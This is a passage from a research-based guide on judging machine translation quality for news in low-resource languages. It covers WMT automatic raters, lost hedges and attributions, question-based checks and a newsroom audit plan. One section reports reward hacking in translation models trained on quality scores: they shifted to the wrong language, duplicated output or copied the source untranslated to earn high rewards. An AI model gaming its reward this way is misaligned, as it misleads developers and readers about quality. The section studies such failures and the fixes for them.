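| Source-only baseline | Source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

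The last two rows are deliberately handicapped raters. The source-only baseline predicts how well systems will translate a passage without using any translation, so it gives all translations of that passage the same score. It is right only when the human evaluator also scored two translations equally, which happened in 19.3% of comparisons. Random guessing that never predicted a tie would be right in half of the remaining comparisons, or about 40% of the total. GPT-4.1's 0.489 is not much better than that, and even YiSi-1's 0.558 is modest.

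The translation-only baseline scored 0.494 on single passages, slightly higher than GPT-4.1, without using the source. It cannot check faithfulness without the source, so its score can only come from the quality of the writing and other clues in the output. An auditor who reads that a rater agrees with people 50% of the time should therefore ask how often a translation-only rater agrees with them on the same material.

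GPT-4.1 may have done poorly on individual passages partly because language models tend to give round numbers. If it gives two translations 85 each and the human prefers one, that comparison counts against it. Averaging over hundreds of passages hides the problem. GEMBA v2 used a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, but asked it for each score ten times and combined the answers, which breaks many ties. It reached 0.533. The two prompts also differed, so this explanation isn't certain. Lavie and colleagues say that the strong results of the overlap measures need further analysis.

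Averaging also explains why a rater can be useful for choosing a system and nearly useless for checking an article. Suppose a rater's score for a passage typically differs from the human score by 15 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the errors are independent, the typical error of an average over *n* passages is 15/√*n*. That is 0.75 points over a test of 400 passages, but 7.5 points over an article of four. An editor deciding whether to publish that article therefore needs a rater that is accurate on individual passages, even if it already ranks systems well. And if a rater systematically fails to detect hedges dropped in translation, averaging doesn't remove that error, however many passages are included.

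Small differences between systems also need care. Lavie and colleagues calculated that two systems' scores must differ by 2.8 points on chrF, or 6.1 points when GPT-4.1 does the scoring, for 80% confidence that people would also find a significant difference. When Merx and colleagues compared translations of news, Gemini 2.5 Flash led NLLB by only 1.25 points on chrF++, a close relative of chrF. A gap that small is weak evidence that readers would prefer Gemini. Lavie and colleagues warn against using these thresholds in place of significance tests or human evaluation.

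### Good references help and bad ones mislead

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.499 on single passages when given only the source and the translation, and 0.549 when also given a reference. The benefit of a reference depends on its quality. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs whose human reference translation ranked first in the evaluation, such as English–Icelandic, with pairs where it ranked around the middle, such as English–Russian. The system-ranking figures for YiSi-1 and chrF were about 0.15 lower where the reference ranked lower. The figure for GPT-4.1, which used no reference, was only 0.03 lower.

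Overlap measures such as chrF are attractive for low-resource languages because they need no training in the language, whereas trained scorers have little data to learn from. But overlap measures depend entirely on the reference translation, so faults like those native speakers found in the Hausa and isiZulu references distort the scores.

### Finding the error

A program that marks translation errors could be more useful than one that only gives a score, since a bilingual reader could go straight to the problem. WMT25 tested how well programs do this by comparing the characters they marked with those marked by a human evaluator. A complete match gets an F1 score of 100, and a correctly located error with the wrong severity gets half credit. According to Lavie and colleagues, the best average among the main automatic entries was 13.5, while a second human evaluator scored 47.5.

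The Maasai figures were far higher, 35 for the automatic raters and 93 for the second human, but Maasai evaluators often marked a whole passage as one error. If two people each mark all 600 characters of a passage, they agree perfectly without having located a specific error. This may also explain how the second human could reach 93 even though evaluators' Maasai scores had a very low correlation. The evaluators may have agreed that nearly everything was bad but not on which translation was worse. An auditor should check how long the marks usually are before comparing such figures across languages.

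The raters may have scored poorly partly because the answer key was incomplete. For *Beyond Prompts*, three professional linguists independently marked errors in 600 English–Russian translations from WMT24 and WMT25. The researchers used two of the linguists as the standard and scored everyone else against them, including the third linguist and WMT's evaluators. *Beyond Prompts* matched whole marks instead of characters, so its figures are not comparable with those from WMT25.

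| Who or what marked the errors | F1 | Serious errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models, combined by another | 52.1 | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with the best prompt and examples | 48.7 | 74.7% |
| Third linguist | 45.5 | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with the GEMBA-MQM prompt | 31.3 | 45.0% |
| xCOMET-XXL, a trained scorer that marks errors | 24.3 | 33.5% |
| WMT's own evaluators | 20.6 | 26.6% |

WMT's evaluators missed nearly three-quarters of the errors linguists considered serious. A rater tested against such evaluators loses points for finding real errors they overlooked. For English–Russian, the best prompted models now locate errors about as well as an expert, at roughly a twentieth of the cost.

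That is strong evidence for Russian, but it is hard to apply to Wolof. The researchers repeated the test on five other language pairs, all among English, German, Chinese, Italian and Czech. The method also depends on good examples in the prompt. In an earlier stage with GPT-5.2, results improved when the prompt included examples that linguists had marked together and agreed on. Examples from WMT's evaluators lowered F1 to 37.0, from 39.3 with no examples. Two examples gave fairly stable results, so it might be worth having the bilingual evaluators for a small language spend an afternoon agreeing on a handful. Nobody seems to have tried this for a low-resource language.

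### Translations that fail completely

Lavie and colleagues tested whether raters catch translations that are wrong from start to finish, using translations that a human evaluator had scored below 10 out of 100. Many were in the wrong variety or script: Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, Latin letters instead of Serbian Cyrillic, or a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri. The table gives F1 scores in percent, which combine the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were justified.

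| Rater | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 98 | 78 | 86 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 |
| Polyic-3, a relative of COMET | 81 | 67 | 33 |
| COMETKiwi | 84 | 58 | 55 |
| chrF | 80 | 36 | 17 |
| Source-only baseline | 76 | 18 | 8 |

In the Arabic column, Claude 4's 77 looks respectable until one sees that a baseline with no access to the translation got 76. Many other raters also got 76 or 77. The reason is arithmetic. If a share *s* of all translations are failures, a program that flags every translation catches all of them, and a share *s* of its alarms are correct, so:

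F1 = 2*s* / (1 + *s*)

An F1 of 76% corresponds to *s* = 61%, so evidently about six in ten of the Arabic translations were failures, and flagging every translation as a failure scored well. Failures were much rarer in Bhojpuri, where the same strategy scored only about 18, so Claude 4's F1 of 61 there is a real achievement. An auditor who reads that a rater detects failures "with 76% F1" therefore needs to know how common failures were, and should calculate what a program that flags everything would have scored.

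Even these figures overstate how well the raters work, because the researchers chose the best cut-off for each rater after seeing the human scores. A publisher starting in a new language would have to guess the cut-off. No rater was best in every language. Polyic-3 beat Claude 4 in Bhojpuri but fell far behind it in Serbian.

A separate program that identifies languages and scripts is better at catching this type of failure. Checking for Cyrillic letters takes a few lines of code. Telling Egyptian Arabic from Standard Arabic, or Sutsilvan from the other Romansh varieties, is harder and may need a native speaker.

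Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) built a WMT25 challenge set, mainly for Japanese and Chinese, to test other extreme cases, including empty outputs and mixed-language text. Summarizing all the challenge sets, Lavie and colleagues list several major weaknesses in automatic metrics. Scores were unstable on very poor output, could reward fluent text unrelated to the source, and agreed poorly with human ratings in low-resource languages.

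### What changed in 2026

Language models improved quickly as raters after WMT25. The official results of the next round appeared in October 2026 in *Findings of the WMT26 Shared Task on Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Systems*, whose subtitle is "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, a report from the Chinese company Tencent, reproduce its averages for eight priority language pairs:

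| Rater | Uses a reference | Ranking systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| GEMBA variant with Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi | No | 0.724 | 0.426 |

Prompted language models now lead at scoring single passages as well as whole systems, even without a reference translation, which newsrooms rarely have. The choice of model matters, though, since the older Llama model did worse than chrF on passages.

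The rise from 0.489 to about 0.73 does not show the size of the improvement, because WMT changed the passage measure. The new measure takes translations that an evaluator saw on the same screen and correlates the differences between their automatic scores with the differences between their human scores. It gives large errors more weight than slight preferences and penalizes ties less, which probably favors language models. The references also changed. Most human references at WMT25 were written from scratch, while WMT (2026) planned to use corrected or automatically selected machine translations. Comparing rows within the same table is safest, and there the best prompted models clearly outperform chrF on passages.

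The averages are also a poor guide to small languages. Of the eight pairs, only English–Northern Sámi includes a language with so little text. The average would still be 0.736 if a rater scored 0.78 on the other seven pairs and only 0.43 on Sámi (both scores are invented). An auditor working on a small language should look for the result for that language, or for the closest one available.

*Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026), which describes one entry, explains why such results are hard to improve. Garland and Berger needed translations of known quality to tune their prompt for Northern Sámi, but they had no human judgments and neither speaks the language. They treated 1,000 passages from training data as error-free and damaged another 1,000 by inserting random words or source text, deleting words and disrupting the punctuation. They describe the result as "nowhere near equivalent"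 to real data. Damage of this kind usually makes a text ungrammatical, so a rater could learn to spot it without comparing the translation with its source, and could then miss a fluent sentence that presents a rumour as fact.

WMT26 also introduced a task close to what a publisher wants, in which automatic raters answered yes or no to whether a passage was free of errors and could be published without a human check (WMT, 2026). Their answers were scored against human evaluators' marks, so if the evaluators missed a hedge lost in translation, a rater that called the passage error-free was counted as correct.

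Automatic raters are more consistent than people, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. Tencent's rater, TransRubric, is a prompted model that checks translations against a list of criteria. *Hy-MT3* compares it with ten annotators majoring in English on 651 translations between Chinese and English. When TransRubric scored the same translation ten times, its scores had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 for the ten annotators' scores. But it was only slightly more accurate than a typical annotator at picking the better of two translations. It agreed with the experts' verdict in 59.9% of pairs, while the annotators averaged 54.7%. A rater that overlooks attribution will do so every time, so repeating the scoring will make a wrong score look reliable without correcting it.

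### The same score in different languages

A publisher can use one cutoff for all languages, such as publishing anything that scores above 85, only if 85 means the same quality in French as in Hausa. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested whether scores are comparable across languages by producing translations of controlled quality in several languages and scoring them with nine automatic metrics. Translations of equal quality received different scores depending on the language. The paper proposes adjusting the scores so that their distributions match across languages.

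A trained scorer can introduce bias before it judges a translation, when it divides the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary lacks the letters of a script, the scorer may replace different words with the same "unknown" symbol and be unable to tell them apart. The WMT26 programme published by Machine Translate includes a paper titled "Translation Metrics Cannot Judge What Their Tokeniser Deletes" and another on correcting the resulting bias in COMET for Indian scripts. An auditor can check for the worst form of the problem by changing one important word in each of a few sentences and seeing whether the scorer's tokeniser produces different tokens.

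Training data can also bias the scores. Lavie and colleagues note that trained scoring models tend to reflect the quality typical of a language in their training data, so they are likely to give lower scores to translations into low-resource languages in general. A good Bhojpuri translation may then score poorly because earlier Bhojpuri translations were poor. A newsroom using a threshold set on French would reject it, and might wrongly conclude that it can't publish in Bhojpuri at all.

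Researchers have started to fill this gap for African languages. *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* (2024) collected human evaluations of translations in 13 of them, using simplified MQM guidelines because the full ones were too complex for many evaluators. The researchers then built AfriCOMET from a model trained on more African-language text, and taught it to score translations using human judgments from better-resourced languages. Its scores had a correlation of 0.441 with the human ones, the best result at the time, but this leaves much of the variation between translations unexplained.

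*SSA-COMET* (2025) went further by collecting tens of thousands of judgments of translated news from more than a dozen African language pairs. The resulting raters clearly outperformed AfriCOMET. They were also competitive with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest prompted model in that comparison, particularly in Twi, Luo and Yoruba. Newer general models may have overtaken them since, but the result suggests that judgments in the language itself are worth paying for. Such judgments also make it possible to check whether a rater works in that language, which testing on Chinese and German cannot show.

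### Would a rater notice a missing hedge?

An automatic metric's overall agreement with human scores doesn't show whether it detects lost hedges or evidentials. Hedges are rare enough that a metric could ignore them all and still top the WMT rankings, as could a translation system. Human scores are also an imperfect guide when evaluators overlook a lost hedge or evidential.

No published test of translation raters seems to isolate certainty or attribution. Belem and colleagues validated a judge that compares certainty, but only between two English texts. The closest work is two WMT26 papers in Machine Translate's programme, on omissions and grammar. "QEbreak" audits whether raters treat omissions and additions differently, which matters when a system drops an attribution. "Obligatory Slots" concerns distinctions that the source does not make. According to its full title, a rater without a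 reference doesn't penalise a translation for leaving them out. That problem would affect evidentials. For example, a rater can't tell from the English sentence "Eleven people have died" which past-tense ending is right in Turkish.

An auditor can build a direct test from the paired challenge set described in the previous section. For each pair, a bilingual journalist writes two translations, one that states the claim as fact and one that states it as a possibility. The rater then scores both translations against each source:

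| Source | "Approved" in the target language | "May have approved" in the target language |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry approved the sale. | Should score higher | Should score lower |
| The ministry may have approved the sale. | Should score lower | Should score higher |

The rater passes a pair only if it gets both rows right. A rater that ignores the source and rewards, say, confident prose or shorter sentences gives each translation the same score in both rows, so it gets at most one row right and passes no pairs. Random guessing would pass a quarter of the pairs. The same design works for attribution, with "two officials said" present in one source and absent from the other.

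This test takes little work because it needs no human scores. Two people can write and check 50 pairs in a day or so, and the auditor can reuse them for every new rater. It also helps to record the size of each difference as well as its direction. If a rater deducts two points for losing "may have" and five for a spelling mistake, no threshold on the total score will protect readers from false certainty.

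A rater that passes this test may still miss a lost hedge in a long article, where many other things affect the score. But if it passes only about a quarter of the pairs, an auditor can stop using its scores as evidence of whether a translation preserves certainty, whatever its rank at WMT.

### Checking by question and answer

Another approach replaces the overall score with questions about the content. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) designed *AskQE* for people who need to decide whether to use a translation in a language they can't read. For an English source it works in four steps:

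1. A language model writes questions about the facts in the source.
2. It answers them from the source.
3. A system translates the translation back into English, and the model answers the same questions from that text.
4. A program compares the two sets of answers, and a mismatch suggests an error.

The method was developed on sentences about COVID-19 with errors added on purpose, then tested on real errors in biomedical translations, where it agreed with human ratings better than the other quality estimation methods tried. It also gives an editor something to act on, because two different answers to "How many people died?" show what is wrong in a way that a score of 62 doesn't.

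Whether the method catches lost hedges depends on the questions. Take the unfaithful Swahili version of the outbreak story, which says that health authorities have confirmed where the outbreak began. The questions and answers might be:

| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the outbreak start? | At the river port | At the river port |
| Is it certain that it started there? | No, it may have | Yes, it is confirmed |
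| Who says so? | Health minister Lena Moru | Health authorities |

The first question is a natural one for someone listing facts, but asking it reveals no error because it assumes the location is known. The other two correspond to the certainty and source columns of the claim record. A newsroom could ask them about every claim instead of letting the model choose what to ask. Comparing the answers also requires care, because a program that measures word overlap may treat "the river port" and "possibly the river port" as nearly the same.

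Questions drawn from the source also can't reveal additions. If the translation of the outbreak story contains an invented sentence about grain exports, no question drawn from the original would lead to it. Finding it requires also drawing questions from the translation and looking for the answers in the source. The model must be allowed to answer "The text does not say", or it may guess.

Back-translation is a weak point in low-resource languages because it can lose a hedge that the translation kept or restore one that it lost. A model can instead answer directly from the Swahili text. This removes one source of error and relies on reading, which models usually do better than writing in a small language. But a model that misreads the language will give wrong answers either way. If the same model made the translation, it may also mistake its own error for the original meaning, so it is better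 to use a different model for the check.

An auditor should test the check on translations whose errors are known before using it on live news. Ten faithful articles and ten with one planted change each, such as a missing "may" or a different source, would give a first idea of how many errors it catches and how often it raises false alarms. If the answers from faithful Swahili articles are often wrong, the model's Swahili is too weak for the check, and finding no errors in other articles is not evidence that they are faithful.

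## What happens when models are trained on quality scores

Developers can use an automatic quality score to train a translation model as well as to check one. A model trained this way can learn to produce any error that the score overlooks.

Developers usually improve a translation model by training it on source texts paired with good translations, which low-resource languages lack. Quality estimation needs no reference translations, so developers can use source text alone, such as English news. The model translates the text, a scorer rates the results, and training makes output like the highly rated translations more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, with the score as the reward.

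Much recent work uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several translations of the same sentence, and each translation *k* receives a reward *r*ₖ. Its advantage is:

Aₖ = (rₖ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of translations with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. The reward is the only information the model gets about what makes a translation good.

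Training on quality scores can improve a translation model. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) trained two small versions of NLLB-200 to translate from English into 13 languages, including Basque, Swahili, Tibetan and Yoruba. Their reward averaged COMETKiwi with LaBSE, a model that measures how similar two sentences in different languages are in meaning. The training used about 1,000 English sentences and a single graphics card, and it increased overlap with reference translations in all 13 languages, by up to 5.03 points on chrF++.

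Readers noticed only the largest gains. In blind comparisons of 50 pairs per language, people preferred the new Traditional Chinese translations 68% of the time and the old ones 8%. They had no clear preference in Turkish, Bengali or Polish. Nobody judged the Yoruba output, where the larger model gained 0.12 points on chrF++ but scored lower on COMET-22. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score with outputs the score's designers did not want. This doesn't require intent, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

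### Bad outputs with good scores

*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking in low-resource translation. It examines MetricX, which scores translations from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). The table shows the MetricX scores of four outputs that should all have been Chinese translations of an English sentence about making gymnastics safer.

| Output | MetricX score |
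|---|---|
| Chinese, with an added clause about athletes not having to worry about safety | −2.05 |
| Korean translation | −2.36 |
| Chinese translation, written twice | −2.91 |
| English paraphrase | −3.08 |

All four outputs are failures. The third repeats an ordinary translation. MetricX can score a translation with or without a reference, and its input is all the texts joined together, so it can treat the second copy as a reference that matches the translation perfectly. This output also turns USA Gymnastics into a general American sports association, which may have lowered its score. The example includes no correct, unrepeated translation for comparison, so it shows that bad outputs can score close to the top, but not that they outscore good ones.

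In another example, which is closer to news, the source says that the head of the doorbell company Ring started it because he couldn't hear his doorbell from his garage workshop. One Chinese output says that the company's main business was at first to attract customers with doorbells. MetricX gave this invented claim −3.70, a smaller penalty than MQM usually gives for one major error. An output that paraphrased the sentence in English instead of translating it scored −0.66.

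Liu and colleagues then trained LLaMAX3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the MetricX score alone. The share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. In some language directions, models trained this way learned to repeat the source sentence untranslated, and a quality estimation model can rate that copy as perfect. A much smaller model learned to write every translation twice, though the larger ones did not.

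### A reward for covering the source

Liu and colleagues repaired the reward by adding two checks. A language identifier catches output in the wrong language, and a word aligner looks for source words and translated words that match in meaning. If the source has *m* words, the translation has *n*, and the aligner finds *a* matching pairs, then precision is *a*/*n* and recall is *a*/*m*. Combining them gives:

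F1 = 2*a* / (*m* + *n*)

Invented words increase *n* without adding matches, and omitted words reduce *a*, so both lower F1. The full reward is:

- −25, if the output is in the wrong language
- quality score + 20 × F1, otherwise

The table applies this to a 20-word source. The quality scores are invented, but they follow the pattern above, in which bad outputs score slightly better than a good one.

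| Translation | Quality score | F1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, 20 words | −3.0 | 1.00 | 17.0 |
| Complete, plus ten invented words | −2.0 | 0.80 | 14.0 |
| Half missing, ten words | −2.5 | 0.67 | 10.8 |
| Wrong language | −2.0 | not used | −25.0 |

The complete translation has the worst quality score but receives the highest reward. Copying source words into the translation would also produce perfect matches, so another program finds passages in a second language and hides them from the aligner.

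The repaired reward worked much better. LLaMAX3's average xCOMET score across 1,414 language directions rose from 64.97 to 71.34, with output in the wrong language given the minimum score. The average rating from Gemini 3 Flash, which Liu and colleagues did not use in training, rose from 57.25 to 67.03 out of 100. Translation length also moved closer to that of the human references, which averaged 62 tokens. The model's translations averaged 83 tokens before training, 40 after training on MetricX alone, and 65 with the repaired reward.

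Human judges agreed that the translations had improved. From Azerbaijani into Portuguese, they preferred the new model's version in 42% of cases, called the two equal in 34%, and preferred the old model's in 24%. From English into Kannada, the figures were 51%, 39% and 10%. The judges chose the better translation overall, so their choices don't measure faithfulness separately. The new model also still scored lower on overlap with the references (19.49) than a version of NLLB-200 with about a sixth of its parameters (24.32).

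Liu and colleagues also varied the weight on word alignment. As they raised it from 0 to 20, overlap with the references improved from 12.88 to 19.71, while the MetricX and xCOMET scores got slightly worse. A developer who looked only at those two scores would have left the aligner out.

Other teams have found and patched different failures. In *Translation with Thought* (2026), a model raised its reward with vague paraphrases and copied source words, and the researchers responded by adding BLEU, which requires reference translations that are rarely available in a low-resource language. The reward in *PEGRL* (2026) penalizes extremely long output. Each patch covers a failure that somebody noticed, and these failures were easier to notice than a missing "reportedly" in a fluent translation.

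### What one missing hedge costs

The formula makes it possible to work out how much Liu and colleagues' repair penalises a lost hedge. Suppose a 20-word source contains "reportedly", and the translation omits it but matches everything else. There are 19 matches and the translation has 19 words:

F1 = 2 × 19 / (20 + 19) ≈ 0.974

The omission that turns a rumour into a fact lowers the alignment part of the reward from 20 to about 19.5. Leaving out "quickly" would lower it by exactly the same amount, because word alignment measures how many words are missing, whatever they mean. Leaving out a six-word phrase about the colour of a building would lower it by 3.5, seven times as much.

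What follows is inference from the formulas, since Liu and colleagues did not test hedges. The loss of 0.5 is small, but GRPO divides each difference by the spread of rewards within the group, so the effect depends on the other translations. Suppose a group has eight translations that are identical except that four keep "reportedly" and four drop it:

| Case | Reward with hedge | Reward without hedge | Advantage with hedge | Advantage without hedge |
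|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score is the same for both | 17.0 | 16.5 | +1 | −1 |
| Quality score is 1 point higher without the hedge | 17.0 | 17.5 | −1 | +1 |

In the first case, the small penalty becomes a strong push to keep the hedge. In the second, a one-point preference for the more confident sentence becomes an equally strong push to drop it. When the translations also differ in other ways and their rewards have a standard deviation of 3, a difference of 0.5 changes the advantage by only about 0.17. If all eight translations drop the hedge, training has no better example to reinforce. This is most likely when the model can barely express the hedge in the target language.

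So the word-alignment repair may or may not protect hedges, depending mainly on whether the confident version gets a higher quality score. Running the paired test from the previous section would show this before training begins.

Dividing by the spread can also make training unstable. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues found that after long training, their model's Tibetan translations all received nearly the same reward. Dividing by such a small spread magnified tiny differences into large changes to the model, and its chrF++ score fell below 2 out of 100. They avoided this by keeping an earlier version of the model, which they could identify only because they had Tibetan reference translations to check it against.

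Some changes to certainty and attribution would probably not lower a reward based on word alignment. If a translation replaces "said" with "confirmed", the aligner may still match the two verbs because their meanings are close. In Cusco Quechua, *Para-sha-n-si* ("It is raining, I'm told") and *Para-sha-n-mi* ("It is raining, I see") are each a single word. An aligner that compares whole words could match either of them to "raining", in which case the reward would be the same for hearsay and eyewitness testimony.

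One of Liu and colleagues' examples includes a hedge. The English source says researchers inferred that the central shaft of a feather was "likely" a later development. A Polish output that Liu and colleagues present as an over-translation says the shaft may have evolved later, and adds that other features may have existed earlier. The output still hedges, but "may" is weaker than "likely", while the human reference uses the Polish word for "probably". MetricX scored the output −3.17. One sentence can't show how training affects hedges in general.

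### When the training score is also the test

Training on a score also makes that score less useful for evaluation. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference. It arises when a developer uses a metric to build or run a system, then judges the system with the same metric or a related one. They cite earlier work in which models optimised for the metric BLEURT produced absurd translations that BLEURT scored highly.

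Interference can occur without training. In one of their experiments, a model translated each English sentence into Chinese 20 times. COMET-22 scored each translation using the others as references, and the highest-scoring one was selected. The table compares the selected translations with the model's ordinary output. Higher is better except for MetricX, which here counts errors.

| Metric | Ordinary output | Selected by COMET-22 |
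|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 87.22 | 88.38 |
| COMETKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 |
| MetricX | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 |

Scores rise on COMET-22 and two other trained metrics but fall clearly on chrF. Some of the improvement may be real, since people in other studies have preferred translations selected this way, and chrF penalises good wording that differs from the reference. But when Pombal and colleagues compared COMET scores with human judgments of a similar system, the COMET scores were inflated there too. The three trained metrics were trained on similar data and can favour the same kinds of translation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

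Lavie and colleagues ran a larger check using WMT25, where some of the competing systems had probably been tuned to automatic metrics. They recalculated how well each rater ranked systems, counting only the systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, which were mostly general language models and public translation services.

| Rater | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
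| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| Translation-only baseline | 0.572 | 0.684 |

Without the systems thought to be tuned, COMET-22's agreement with people rose by 0.06, while chrF and GPT-4.1 barely changed. The baseline that doesn't use the source text gained the most. One explanation is that tuning had raised translations' scores on this baseline more than it had improved them for people who compared them with the source. But removing systems also changes how hard the remaining ones are to rank, and Lavie and colleagues had to estimate which systems were tuned, so the comparison doesn't prove this.

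A language model used as a judge may not be independent of the systems it scores. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) included a prompted language model among their metrics, partly to reduce the advantage of tuned systems. They found that some participants had used the same prompt as a reward. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, they used chrF++ instead, because nobody had established that the other metrics worked in those languages.

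A buyer should therefore ask a vendor which scores it used to filter training data, to reward the model during training, and to choose between candidate translations. If the vendor used COMETKiwi for any of these, a high score from COMETKiwi or a closely related metric is poor evidence of quality. Pombal and colleagues partly correct for this by using the scores of less affected metrics to predict what the affected metric's score would otherwise have been. Their method ranked translations more accurately for most language pairs in WMT24, but it still relies on other automatic scores.

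### Preference training against omission and invention

Preference training uses pairs of translations of the same source, one marked as better, and makes the model more likely to write the better one. Developers often use quality estimation scores to choose the better translation. *M²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares two of these scores with coverage, the share of the source's meaning that a translation keeps, as judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash. The scores were reliable for translations that kept nearly everything or very little. But between 30% and 80% coverage, they were often too high for fluent translations with missing or invented content.

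Their fix multiplies the quality score by a factor that depends on how well the content matches: 1.0 for a full match, 0.7 or 0.3 for a partial match, and 0.1 for none. GPT-4o-mini chooses the category. Suppose a fluent translation with an omission scores 90 for quality and a clumsy but complete one scores 80. If the first is a partial match with a factor of 0.7, its score drops to 63. The second stays at 80, so the complete translation is now preferred.

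This design works better than counting words for short words that matter a lot to the meaning, because the penalty need not depend on length. If the classifier treats a missing "reportedly" as a partial mismatch, the translation loses 30% of its score. Wang and colleagues tested omission and invention in general and did not report results for hedges or attributions separately, so it is unknown whether the classifier would detect the missing word.

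Experts judged 450 translations between English and Chinese, German and Japanese, with extra weight on difficult cases. They considered 72.67% of the original model's translations a full match, compared with 89.11% after training and 87.11% for GPT-4o-mini, which had supplied half of the candidate translations. The experts did not judge a model with ordinary preference training, so this result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the faithfulness penalty. An automatic comparison suggests that the method as a whole made a difference. After ordinary preference training, 6.1% of translations had coverage between 30% and 80%, almost the same as after training on the best-ranked translations alone. With the new method, the share was 3.0%.

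Word alignment also has drawbacks in preference training. Wang and colleagues report that an earlier method based on it often improved alignment but lowered general quality. In their tests, word alignment was also worse than a language model at detecting partial errors. But a language model can detect these errors only in languages it handles well. Wang and colleagues leave low-resource languages to future work, and a word aligner may be more dependable for many of them.

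Their method also calls for caution in news because, as training continues, the reward depends less on the outside scores and more on the probability the model assigns to each translation. This makes sense for reducing inventions, since the model gave lower probabilities to translations with poor coverage, but it may not work for dropped hedges. When Belem and colleagues had models rewrite English, always choosing the most probable word made claims more certain, which suggests that the confident version is often the more probable one. If translation works the same way, rewarding probable translations could make models drop hedges more often.

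### Does preference training favour confident text?

Chatbot developers also train general language models on people's preferences between answers, and those models now do much of the world's translation. This training could easily favour fluent, confident text. A rater who can't read the source can judge only the translation's fluency, and "the ministry approved the sale" reads more smoothly than "the ministry reportedly may have approved the sale". Quality estimation models were also trained on human ratings, and Wang and colleagues' results show that these models favour fluent text even when some of its content is wrong.

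That is still a conjecture about hedges. Fluency is different from confidence, and a translation can keep its "reportedly" and still be fluent. There is also evidence that training on human preferences doesn't always strengthen claims. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI presumably trained this way, weakened more claims than it strengthened in Belem and colleagues' news task. Raters may reward caution in some settings, such as medical questions, and a model could carry that habit over to other tasks.

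Researchers can test directly whether preference training makes models drop hedges by using open models whose developers publish versions from before and after that training. Both versions would translate a paired challenge set like the one described earlier. The earlier version may need a few sample translations in its prompt, because it has had less training in following instructions, and the later version should get the same ones. If the later version loses more hedges, preference training is the likely cause. If both lose the same number, the losses probably come from the original training text.

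Better rewards could improve faithfulness too. The two repairs above reduced added and missing content, and prompted language models have become better at evaluating single passages. A developer could have such a model answer the claim record's questions about how certain each claim is and who vouches for it, and make the reward depend heavily on the answers. No one seems to have published an attempt to do this for news. Like the paired tests, it would need both hedged and unhedged sentences, and some pairs kept out of training.

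## Auditing a news translation system step by step

Suppose that a news site in Kenya publishes 40 articles a day in English and wants to offer them in Luo as well. Luo has millions of speakers but far less digital text than Swahili, and only one editor and a few freelancers at the site read both languages. A model can translate all 40 articles in minutes. Before publishing the results, the site needs to know how often a claim would reach Luo readers with the wrong certainty or the wrong source. An audit that answers this has nine steps:

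1. Write down what the translations are for, who will read them and which direction they go.
2. Draw a random sample from everything the system translated over several weeks.
3. List the claims in each source article before anyone opens the translation.
4. Hide the source text, and the name of the system, from the evaluators.
5. Have two people judge each claim separately.
6. Send disagreements to a third person, who sees both texts.
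7. Estimate how often claims changed, with a range of uncertainty.
8. Compare the result with a release rule that the publisher set in advance.
9. Repeat the audit when the model, the prompt or the settings change.

All figures for the Luo service are invented, but the calculations apply to any audit of this kind.

### Purpose, direction and disputed names

The site translates only from English into Luo, for general readers, so a good result would not be evidence that the same model can help its reporters follow Luo radio. Besides the claim-by-claim requirement, the specification needs a list of names that commit a publisher to one side of a dispute.

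On 10 February 2025, Japan's public broadcaster NHK shut down an AI translation service because of one such name. The service translated the live subtitles of NHK's English-language channel into other languages. According to the AI Incident Database's *NHK to end multilingual subtitle service* (2025), a copy of a Japanese news report, NHK used Google's translation system. During a story that day on China's reaction to a Japan–US summit, an employee noticed that the Chinese subtitles read "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture". Japan controls these islands and calls them the Senkaku Islands. China, which also claims them, calls them Diaoyu. NHK also checked the previous week's subtitles and found similar mistakes.

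NHK withdrew the subtitles in all nine languages, according to a Japan News report that the same database reproduces as *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025). NHK's president, Nobuo Inaba, said that the service was inappropriate for NHK because its translations were unstable, and that the broadcaster urgently needed its own AI translation system.

Diaoyu is the usual name in Chinese text from the mainland, so a system that favours likely words will tend to choose it. The name would be correct in a quotation from a Chinese official, but such an official would be unlikely to place the islands in Okinawa Prefecture. The subtitle refers to the right islands but misrepresents NHK's stance.

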